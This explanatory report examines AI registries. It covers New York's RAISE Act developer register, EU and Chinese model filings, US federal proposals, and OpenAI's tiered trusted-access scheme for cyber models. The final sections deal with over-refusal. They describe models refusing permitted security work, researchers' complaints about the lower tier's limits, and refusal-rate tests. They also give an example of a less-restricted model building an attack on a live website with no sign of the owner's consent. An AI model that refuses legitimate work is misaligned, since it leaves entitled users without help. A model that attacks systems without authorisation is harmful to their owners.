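# Registration and verification of AI developers and users holding restricted capabilities

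## What a registry of AI capabilities records

A registry is a maintained list that records specified details about each developer, model or user in a separate entry. Governments have long kept registries of companies, medicines, chemicals and dangerous pathogens, and some have recently started keeping them for artificial intelligence. An AI registry may list the organisations that build the most capable models, or the people and organisations allowed to use a restricted capability. A restricted capability is a model function, such as advanced cyber work, that is open only to approved users.

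New York State is compiling a list of developers. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before 1 January 2027 through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). They file their business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Under state law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), a state office then publishes the names of those who have filed. A list of users resulted from a dispute in June 2026 between Anthropic and the US Commerce Department, which allowed the company to release its model Claude Mythos 5 only to some "trusted partners". A source told Reuters for *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, but Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release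 of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which ones.

A developer joins New York's list by filing a form. An organisation joins the Mythos 5 list only when the federal government approves it, and everyone else has no access to the model. For either list, checking whether each entry is true requires quite different evidence from checking whether anybody is missing.

### Notifying, registering, licensing, approving

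"Registration" is a loose word in AI policy. It can stand for at least four arrangements, and they give an authority very different powers.

Notification is the lightest requirement. A developer tells an authority that something has happened or is about to happen, and the exchange can end there. New York's register is part of a wider law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state's file of these reports doesn't include developers that have had no incident.

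Registration puts a developer on a standing list. The developer must be listed before or while it acts and must keep its details current, but nobody judges whether it deserves to be there. New York's register resembles a permit system in one respect, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a qualifying model in the state without a current statement on file. But the section sets no test of safety or competence. It requires the developer to file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs.

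Licensing adds a judgement about who may engage in an activity, as *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes it. A product needs a licence before it reaches the market, and the authority can remove the product if it fails to meet the conditions. Doctors and drug manufacturers work under such schemes.

An approved list is a registry of the only people and organisations allowed to use a capability. A licensing authority normally publishes conditions that any applicant can try to meet, but an approved list needs only names, and whoever draws it up can keep the reasons for choosing them private. Some AI companies keep their own approved lists through trusted access programmes, which unlock restricted functions for users who pass the company's checks.

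A missing name means different things under notification, registration and approval. A developer that has sent no notification may have had nothing to report. If a developer is missing from a register, either the law does not cover it or it is breaking the law, and an official has to find out which. A user missing from an approved list has no permission to use the capability but may be using it anyway.

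### What the lists are for

A registry is probably used most often to find out whom to contact, and almost as often to establish who is responsible. McKernon and colleagues pointed out that a company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf when it registers. That name lets a regulator or an injured customer begin a case when they might otherwise have nobody to sue.

Some registries also support inspection. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins register under the Federal Select Agent Program. They disclose which agents they hold, who has access to them and what security measures are in place. Officials then run background checks on key people and inspect the premises, comparing what they find with what the laboratory disclosed. The registration also limits access, since only people the laboratory has named may have access to the agents.

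What an AI registry can do depends on what each entry represents. In a registry of developers, each entry is a company. The list is short and changes slowly, so it is useful for contacting companies and holding them responsible, but officials can't learn from it what a company has built. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) nonetheless argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

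A registry of models can show which models exist, how large they are and what they can do, but it is hard to decide what counts as one model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, was originally a family of eight models, and McKernon and colleagues estimate that fifty or more might go under its name by 2024. Registering each one separately would create too much paperwork for the registrar, while a single entry for all of them could hide a large jump in ability.

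Chip registries record who owns the processors used for AI, how many they own, and where the processors are located. An official could use this information to work out the largest model an owner could train in a given time. The registry would not show whether the owner had trained such a model or used the processors for other work, such as serving customers or forecasting the weather.

A registry of users records who has access to a capability. It is the only one of these lists that bears directly on misuse by customers, and the longest. Anthropic will have one entry in New York's register, while more than a hundred organisations have access to a single Anthropic model. Each organisation has its own staff and passwords, so its entry does not identify the person using the model.

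### Three terms the entries rely on

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). New York uses it to determine who must register. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 10^12 parameters would cross the threshold after about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens. Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware they use. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, kept 40 percent busy, need about 145 days to reach 10^26. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the model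 exists, when there are no abilities to test yet. But compute is only a proxy for risk, and McKernon and colleagues warned that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as better algorithms let later models do more with the same compute.

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which may be required or voluntary, a supplier establishes who a customer is before serving them. Banks do this to combat money laundering, using identity documents, sanctions lists and questions about where the money came from. An AI company may have only an email address and a payment card, which don't prove a user's identity or nationality. This gap mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic could not tell foreign from domestic users in real time,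 so it shut off both models for everyone.

The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. If a laboratory belongs to a holding company, which belongs to a trust that acts for one investor, that investor is the beneficial owner, though the laboratory's own documents may never mention her. A registry that recorded only the holding company would not identify her. New York therefore requires a privately held developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it.

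### True entries and missing ones

A registry is correct if every entry in it is true, and complete if it includes everyone who belongs in it. For example, a state might require every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to register, and its register might read as follows.

| Developer | Largest training run, as filed | Principal owner, as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Ardmore AI | 4 × 10^26 | Its two founders |
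| Brackwater Labs | 2 × 10^26 | A pension fund |
| Corrie Systems | 1.5 × 10^26 | Larch Holdings |
| Dunmore Research | 6 × 10^26 | A listed parent company |
| Eastmoor | 3 × 10^26 | Its chief executive |

Even if all five entries in the register are true, the register is incomplete if a sixth company, Fenwick, trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and never filed. An auditor could spend a year confirming the figure and owner in each entry and never come across Fenwick.

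If Fenwick did not exist, the register would be complete, because the five companies on it would be the only developers. It would still contain two errors if Dunmore's real figure were 9 × 10^26 and Larch Holdings were a shell for Ardmore's founders. The second error would conceal that the same people control two of the five developers.

The two tests can be written as fractions. With Fenwick in hiding, five of the register's five entries are true, and five of the six companies that belong on it are listed. Anyone with the register can count its entries, but counting the companies that belong on it requires already knowing about Fenwick.

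A false statement can also keep a developer off the registry. If Fenwick falsely tells the state that its largest run used 9 × 10^25 operations, it falls below the registration threshold and there is no entry to check. Audits of registrants can catch false statements only from developers that remain on the registry.

Whether a registry is complete also depends on who belongs in it. New York's register covers developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A developer with $300 million in combined revenue could be absent without making the register incomplete, however powerful its model. The holder of an approved list knows whom it has approved, but also needs to know who else has gained access through a shared password or a resold account.

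### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made an early case for a registry in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield and her colleagues wrote that officials knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about such models. They proposed that developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's level be required to register them with a secure government office, in the United States perhaps inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Each developer would describe in confidence the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and its data files.

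Hadfield and colleagues' proposal differed from the European Union's draft AI Act of the time, which would have required developers to enter their models in a public database. They wanted trade secrets to stay confidential and, at first, no substantive duties beyond registration. Registration might later be followed by licensing for uses such as running the power grid.

They also proposed to make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. This is a clever way to enforce registration, because it gives every business customer a reason to ask for proof. But it also makes the scheme more burdensome than it sounds. They named de-registration as a penalty for deceptive or inadequate disclosure. Since nobody could lawfully use a de-registered model, the registration office could take models off the market, which is a large part of what a licensing authority does.

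I am less convinced by the claim that registration helps to sort scrupulous developers from troubling ones, because a register lists only the developers who complied. Requiring registration can make evasion illegal and so give the police grounds to act, but somebody still has to notice the evader by other means. Customers who ask for proof of registration will notice some evaders, but a developer that keeps its model for its own use has no customers.

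A year later, in 2024, Hadfield developed the idea at length in a paper with McKernon and colleagues, on which Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated. They defined a model registry as a central database of the most advanced models, with commercial and safety-relevant information about each. A model would qualify if it met any one of several conditions: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data, or 10^12 parameters active while it runs. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 10^11 parameters and 10^14 tokens needs only about 6 × 10^25 operations to train. It would fall below the compute and parameter thresholds but would have to be registered because of its training data.

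For high-risk fields such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on data from such a field and to models shown to make entry to the field easier. Read literally, the second condition could cover many general-purpose models as they get better at coding.

The proposed entry was long. Besides the developer's legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact, it covered:

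- the model's size, general architecture and training compute;
- the amount, type and provenance of its training data;
- the hardware used to develop it, and the security around its key components;
- which parts of it, if any, the developer had released openly;
- its functions, the results of any evaluations, and how the developer monitors it after release.

To reduce paperwork, developers could register a family of models under its most capable members. They would file a full new entry when a version exceeded the family's best by, say, 20 percent in size, compute or data, and would confirm or correct every entry twice a year. Because companies would be tempted to put all their models into one family, McKernon and colleagues proposed that every member meet the requirements set for the strongest.

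McKernon and colleagues rejected licensing because they judged AI safety standards still too immature to enforce with confidence. Under their proposal, fines would be a percentage of annual turnover, and business users would have to verify that a model was registered. Developers would have to register a model before its public release, so they would not need to file for experiments they abandon. This rule also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and McKernon and colleagues conceded that a model could do harm before release, through theft or a loss of control during testing.

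They judged that the registries of 2024 were a start but did not give governments an adequate view of the leading models' capabilities, architecture, compute and security. New York City had listed its own agencies' algorithmic tools since a mayoral order of 2019. China required providers of certain algorithms to file their name, field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, in a system aimed mainly at effects on public opinion. The European Union's database of high-risk systems served mainly as a contact directory. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no existing model had then reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

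New York State's register does not fill that gap. McKernon and colleagues listed ownership among the optional details, which they considered less vital or less practical to collect. New York requires large developers to file only a few details, and ownership is one of them. The section does not require a model's size, compute or security.

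## How developers are required to register

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law creates the state's register, and other sections of the RAISE Act define who must file. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

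### Who has to file in New York

Section 1428 applies to "large frontier developers". *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill with the final text, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore meets the definition on the first day of training, months before it has a model to test.

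A large frontier developer also passes the $500 million revenue test, which counts all sales by the company and its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would have to include the chain's grocery sales. Sales by a minority investor without control do not count.

The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Companies with headquarters elsewhere aren't exempt, as the National Law Review points out in its compliance guide. The act exempts Empire AI, a public-private computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also defines a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation, which appears to leave out models that government agencies build for themselves.

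Three invented developers show how the tests work. All three offer their models to customers in New York.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Must it register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway, a large laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | Yes |
| Harrow, a well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | No |
| Inver, a software firm that fine-tunes another company's model | 10^23 of its own, added to a model that took 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Probably not |

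Galloway is the kind of company the legislators had in mind.

Harrow has trained a model with twice the threshold, using $4 billion from investors, but it has hardly any sales, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it does not have to register. The act's largest penalties don't apply to it either, because the section that sets them covers only large frontier developers. If Harrow launches a product in February 2027 and takes in $900 million by December, it will have to register from 1 January 2028, almost eleven months after the launch.

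Inver is the hard case because two provisions of the act seem to conflict. One counts the compute of the original training run plus any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which puts Inver's version of the model over the threshold. The other defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and Inver has used only a two-thousandth of the total. The second provision seems the better guide, since otherwise any large company that spent a weekend adjusting an openly released model would have to register. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are outside the definition. It doesn't list fine-tuning among those activities,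 and the National Law Review warns that fine-tuning needs closer assessment.

### What a registrant files

The document is called a disclosure statement. It must list the developer's addresses, including that of each office in New York State, and three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions about the act from the state or other government bodies.

Most of the detail required for registration concerns owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. Listing former owners matters for AI start-ups because their early backers may sell their stakes to new investors within a year or two.

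A publicly traded company has to list only those who own 50 percent or more. Many public companies have no such owner and could file an empty list. A founder who owned 15 percent of the shares but controlled most of the votes through a special class of stock might not appear, depending on how the state interprets "interest", which the act doesn't define.

To file, someone at the company sets up an account on the state's portal, confirms that they have authority to act for the developer, and enters the details.

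The developer doesn't have to state its training compute or its revenue, the two numbers that determine whether it belongs on the register. The transparency reports don't include them either. They cover release dates, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. The state office may prescribe the form and require more information, so it could add both numbers without new legislation. The National Law Review advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" recording their compute assumptions, affiliate revenue and connections to New York. These memoranda would be useful to officials, especially when a company concluded that it did not have to register, but the act doesn't require anyone to submit them.

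### Renewal and publication

A statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or if there is a material change to anything it reported. The act doesn't define "material", but gaining a new investor with 6 percent of a private laboratory would presumably count, since the investor would belong on the list of owners. A laboratory that raises money every six months may therefore have to refile about as often.

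When the office publishes its list of filers, it must leave out the three contacts' details. Section 1428 neither requires nor forbids publishing the owners' names. Journalists may be able to obtain the names even if the office doesn't publish them, because the act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the state's freedom-of-information law but does not mention disclosure statements in that exemption. A developer could still try to rely on the law's general protection for trade secrets.

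### What refusal costs

A large frontier developer that operates without a current statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to any assessments it owes. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a full year. That is 0.073 percent of revenue for the smallest company that could have to register, with $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.005 percent for Galloway, with $8 billion. The office may choose not to impose the penalty, and it must give notice and hold a hearing before it does.

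The assessments could cost more. Each large developer pays a pro rata share of the office's costs, although section 1428 doesn't specify whether the shares depend on size. If the office cost $3 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would owe $500,000. If one of the six didn't register, the other five would owe $600,000 each, which would give them a modest reason to report the unregistered one.

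The office can charge the same $1,000 penalty for each day that a developer "fails to correct false information". It is unclear whether the count starts when the developer files the false statement or when somebody points it out. If it starts at the later date, a developer could file a false list of owners, correct it once caught, and pay almost nothing.

The better-known penalties are in section 1427, which lets the attorney general sue a large developer for failing to publish its safety framework, missing an incident report, making certain misleading statements about risk or breaking its own framework. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The National Law Review treats them as separate from the daily penalty for not filing, which is the natural reading.

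The separation may not be complete. Section 1427 also covers failure to "transmit" a document that the act requires a developer to transmit, and the penalties in section 1428 apply "in addition to any other penalty". The attorney general could argue that filing a statement with the office is a way of transmitting it. If a court agreed, refusing to register could cost a developer $1 million on top of the daily sum. Even for the smallest registrant, $1 million would be 0.2 percent of revenue.

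Section 1428 makes it unlawful to operate unregistered but gives the office no express power to shut a developer down. New York's attorney general has a general power, under a different statute, to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. Such an order would hurt Galloway far more than losing $365,000 a year, because it would lose access to New York's banks, hospitals and publishers. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers, a trade news site.

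### Who has registered, and who checks

Press reports in the first days after the portal opened named no company that had registered. Outsiders can't easily predict who will register because neither the law nor the official announcement named any company that the act covers, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, so the lack of named registrants in November isn't evidence of noncompliance.

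The registrar is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a small new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time employee arrived in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identified him as Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and added that existing department staff were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would follow. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

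Section 1428 does not require DIGIT to check a statement before adding the developer to the published list. There are no inspections or audits of filings. The department's long experience of supervising banks and insurers may help with the ownership lists, but a bank examiner's training is of little use for estimating the size of a training run.

The state also has a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre will have more than 80 scientists and can study only what companies disclose publicly. This restriction makes it less useful to the register. It might show that a registrant's released model is more dangerous than its safety framework suggests, but it couldn't establish how much compute was used for an unreleased model.

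### The European Union asks about models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of individual models. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of New York's threshold, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", whatever the provider's revenue. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies can usually forecast the compute for a large run, so the duty can begin before training ends.

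Under these rules Harrow would have to notify the Commission as soon as it expected to pass 10^25 operations with a model for the European market. Inver probably would not have to. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For Inver that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and it used 10^23. New York could settle its own fine-tuning question with a similar rule.

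The provider's notification includes the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission can do much more than DIGIT to check the information it receives. Its AI Office may demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, through an interface or using the source code. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that nobody has reported, and the Commission can then decide on its own to list it. The criteria include the number of parameters, benchmark results, and the number of users. The Commission can therefore list a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations,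 whereas New York cannot add a developer that falls below its thresholds.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Ignoring exchange rates, €15 million is about 41 times New York's penalty for a year of not filing, although the European figure is a maximum and New York's is a fixed daily rate. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

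### China tests before launch

China's algorithm registration system, in force since 2022, relies mostly on forms filed after publication. The country's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, are stricter. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. This applies regardless of revenue or training compute. Inver would have to file if it offered a public chatbot built on its fine-tuned model. Galloway would not have to file under these rules for a model it used only internally, even if that model were the largest in the country.

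A company with its own model, or a model it has substantially altered, goes through a full filing. A company that only connects its app to a model that has already completed a filing can register with a provincial office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 services with completed filings, 238 of them from that year, and 105 apps and features registered with provincial offices. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers can check these against the published list.

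The applicant does much of the testing under a technical standard from 2024. For example, it must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Officials then test the model with their own questions before accepting the filing. They check mainly for politically forbidden content, so a completed filing is weak evidence about, say, the model's skill at cyber-attacks. But officials do use the product before listing it, a check that New York doesn't attempt.

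This kind of filing is more like a licence than the name suggests. Fines for failing to file an algorithm are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A company that wants to sell to the Chinese public is more likely to worry that the regulator will block its launch or suspend its service.

### The federal gap in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies in the United States to report to the federal government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The requirement lasted about fifteen months and relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. Companies had to describe their training plans, the results of safety tests, who held the finished models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they protected those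 weights.

The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, at which a cluster would need less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. With both sets of reports, an official could have compared the training runs that developers declared with the hardware capable of carrying them out. New York has no equivalent list of computing clusters.

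In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and given companies 30 days to answer its questions. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than the revoked order. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and forbid companies to deploy a model unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a year of penalties would take at least 73 percent of that revenue.

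Under a draft federal law from Anthropic, evaluators, the bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, would register. A list of evaluators could improve the evidence behind a developer's statements, because a regulator would know who had vouched for those statements. But the list couldn't reveal a developer that had never hired an evaluator.

Federal action could also weaken the state register. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing, an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and New York's act is an obvious candidate. If a challenge succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, the country's only public list of large frontier developers could disappear.

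### Compute and revenue as triggers

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that few organisations can cross it by accident. A run of 10^26 operations occupies 20,000 chips for about 145 days, as calculated earlier. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs $139 million. Any developer spending that much has engineers who track every hour of chip use, so it will know how much compute it has used even if the state doesn't.

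But better algorithms make the figure a worse guide to a model's abilities, as McKernon and colleagues warned. If algorithmic improvements halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would need only 10^25 in 2030, and a developer could build an equally capable model without registering. Training compute is also a poor guide to the abilities of a model that becomes more capable by spending longer on each answer, because that work happens after training.

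Knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, causes a more immediate problem. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The original RAISE Act covered such models if their compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains, but the final definition has no such provision. This is probably the most serious loss in the rewrite, since many companies could afford to make a capable distilled model.

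The rewrite also replaced a spending test with the revenue test. The original act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. At the rental price above, almost every company that crossed 10^26 operations would have met that threshold, and Harrow, with a bill of about $278 million, certainly would have. Legislators made the change to match California's frontier AI law, so companies face the same thresholds in both states.

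Revenue has advantages as a trigger. Accountants already audit it, companies can't easily hide it from tax authorities, and a business with $500 million in sales can afford legal help with registering. A revenue trigger also spares university spin-offs and small firms, but registration requires so little that this benefit is modest. Harrow could complete a disclosure statement in an afternoon, although it might fairly complain about its share of the office's costs.

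The drawback of a revenue test is that it measures a company's sales, which can be very different from what it has built. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model above New York's threshold, but under a revenue test the state would have no reason to ask. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want laws to target large developers as companies, have discussed using spending on AI research and development as a trigger. That would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, though accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

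New York requires registration only from developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, which keeps the list short. For a register of only names, owners and contacts, a better rule would include any developer that exceeds the compute threshold and apply the revenue test only to the expensive duties, such as safety frameworks and quarterly risk summaries. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. New York's thresholds are both set in statute, so the legislature would have to pass any changes that DIGIT recommends in the annual reports it must produce from January 2028.

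## How users are admitted to restricted models

New York's register covers developers, not their customers. Developers usually decide for themselves which customers may use their most dangerous functions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity work. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme tries to find out who is using a model because two people can make the same request for opposite reasons. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might be a programmer who plans to repair the code or a thief who has stolen it. Refusing every such request would deny the thief help but also deprive the programmer of a useful tool.

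Applicants for OpenAI's restricted models fill in a form, prove their identity and describe the work they intend to do. OpenAI then assigns each applicant to a tier, unlocks that tier's functions and monitors their use. It can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rules or stops meeting the entry conditions.

### From one check to several tiers

In February, users could get expanded access from OpenAI in two ways. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals from its ordinary models. Security teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme.

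On 14 April OpenAI added tiers to the scheme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. Approved users could use it to reverse-engineer compiled software and look for malware without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Daybreak Red.

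The latest model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI says researchers used it to develop working exploits (programs or techniques that turn flaws into attacks) for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many of the world's servers, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on its own scale (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*). A mistake in admitting users could therefore do far more damage than it could have in February.

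### Applying, and proving a purpose

An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. The applicant also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that its holder is present. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy to another device. The applicant can start the identity check only after meeting the plan and security conditions.

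Organisations apply through a longer form, which an administrator must submit. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills, the work it plans to do and the accounts it will use. The signatory must attest that they have made reasonable enquiries and have authority to act for the organisation. A government ID check follows.

Even a reliable identity check doesn't show what a user intends to do with the model. A freelance penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, can describe her usual work but may not yet have contracts for future jobs. OpenAI's main protection against a false description is legal. Its contract with organisations, the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, makes false information on the form a material breach, and OpenAI also requires the customer to report any change to its answers.

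OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" so that the company would not decide arbitrarily who gets access. The criteria on OpenAI's help page in late November are looser and include "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a one-person consultancy has that ability. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

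### What each tier unlocks

By late November 2026 the arrangement was as follows.

| Approval | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any customer | Ordinary models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals from newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
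| Red plus separate approval | Selected Red organisations | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue is meant for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red also covers work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing and developing exploits.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates an earlier version of this division with two requests. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or flags the chat, but with trusted access the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. In the second, the user asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack. The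 prompt includes the website's address but no evidence that the owner has agreed to the test. At that point OpenAI is relying on its earlier vetting and the user's promise to follow the rules.

Users at every tier are forbidden to steal passwords, deploy malware or test a system without its owner's permission. They also may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers, though OpenAI has a separate programme for security companies that want to do so. A government tier covers the defence of public systems and protected infrastructure. Its terms exclude offensive operations, so an intelligence agency could use it to protect its own network but not to break into a foreign one.

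Most Blue users still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September, and on the later GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports, citing TechCrunch, that some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly released models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is fair, particularly for individuals, who can't apply for Red.

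The number of people admitted is known only roughly. In April OpenAI said it planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By November it said that "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak, a figure that doesn't separate Blue from Red. GPT-6 Cyber began with what Shao calls a "small handful" of customers, and its early users include Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

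### Refusals in OpenAI's own tests

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of how much difference the tiers make. The test measured the share of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, that each model completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
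| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. Out of a thousand such requests, a Blue user would have got help with about 20 and an unapproved customer with about 15. Blue removes an outer layer of filters that screens requests before the model answers, but GPT-5.6 Sol is also trained to refuse the riskiest requests. Blue should help more with routine defensive work that the filters block by mistake, but this test didn't measure that.

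The table does not measure the rate of wrongful refusals, because a refusal is wrongful only if the person asking had permission, and test prompts do not come from real users. One of OpenAI's sample requests, for example, asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies in the Chrome browser. Either a tester with a signed contract or a thief might need that tool. To measure wrongful refusals, OpenAI would have to sample requests from real approved users and check which of those users had authority for the work.

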